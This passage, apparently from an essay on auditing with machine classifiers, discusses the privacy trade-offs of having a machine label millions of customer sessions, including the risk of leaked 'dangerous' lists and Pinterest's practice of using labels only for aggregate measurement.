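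This arrangement also affects customers' privacy. People would read about 3,000 unflagged sessions instead of 30,000, but a machine would read 3 million in full. The machine's labels also create a new risk, since a leaked list of "dangerous" sessions could harm the many customers on it who did nothing wrong. Pinterest reduces this risk by using its labels only to measure overall rates, and never to act against content or users. An auditor trying to catch dangerous users can't restrict the labels in this way, but can delete the labels on sessions that human reviewers find harmless.
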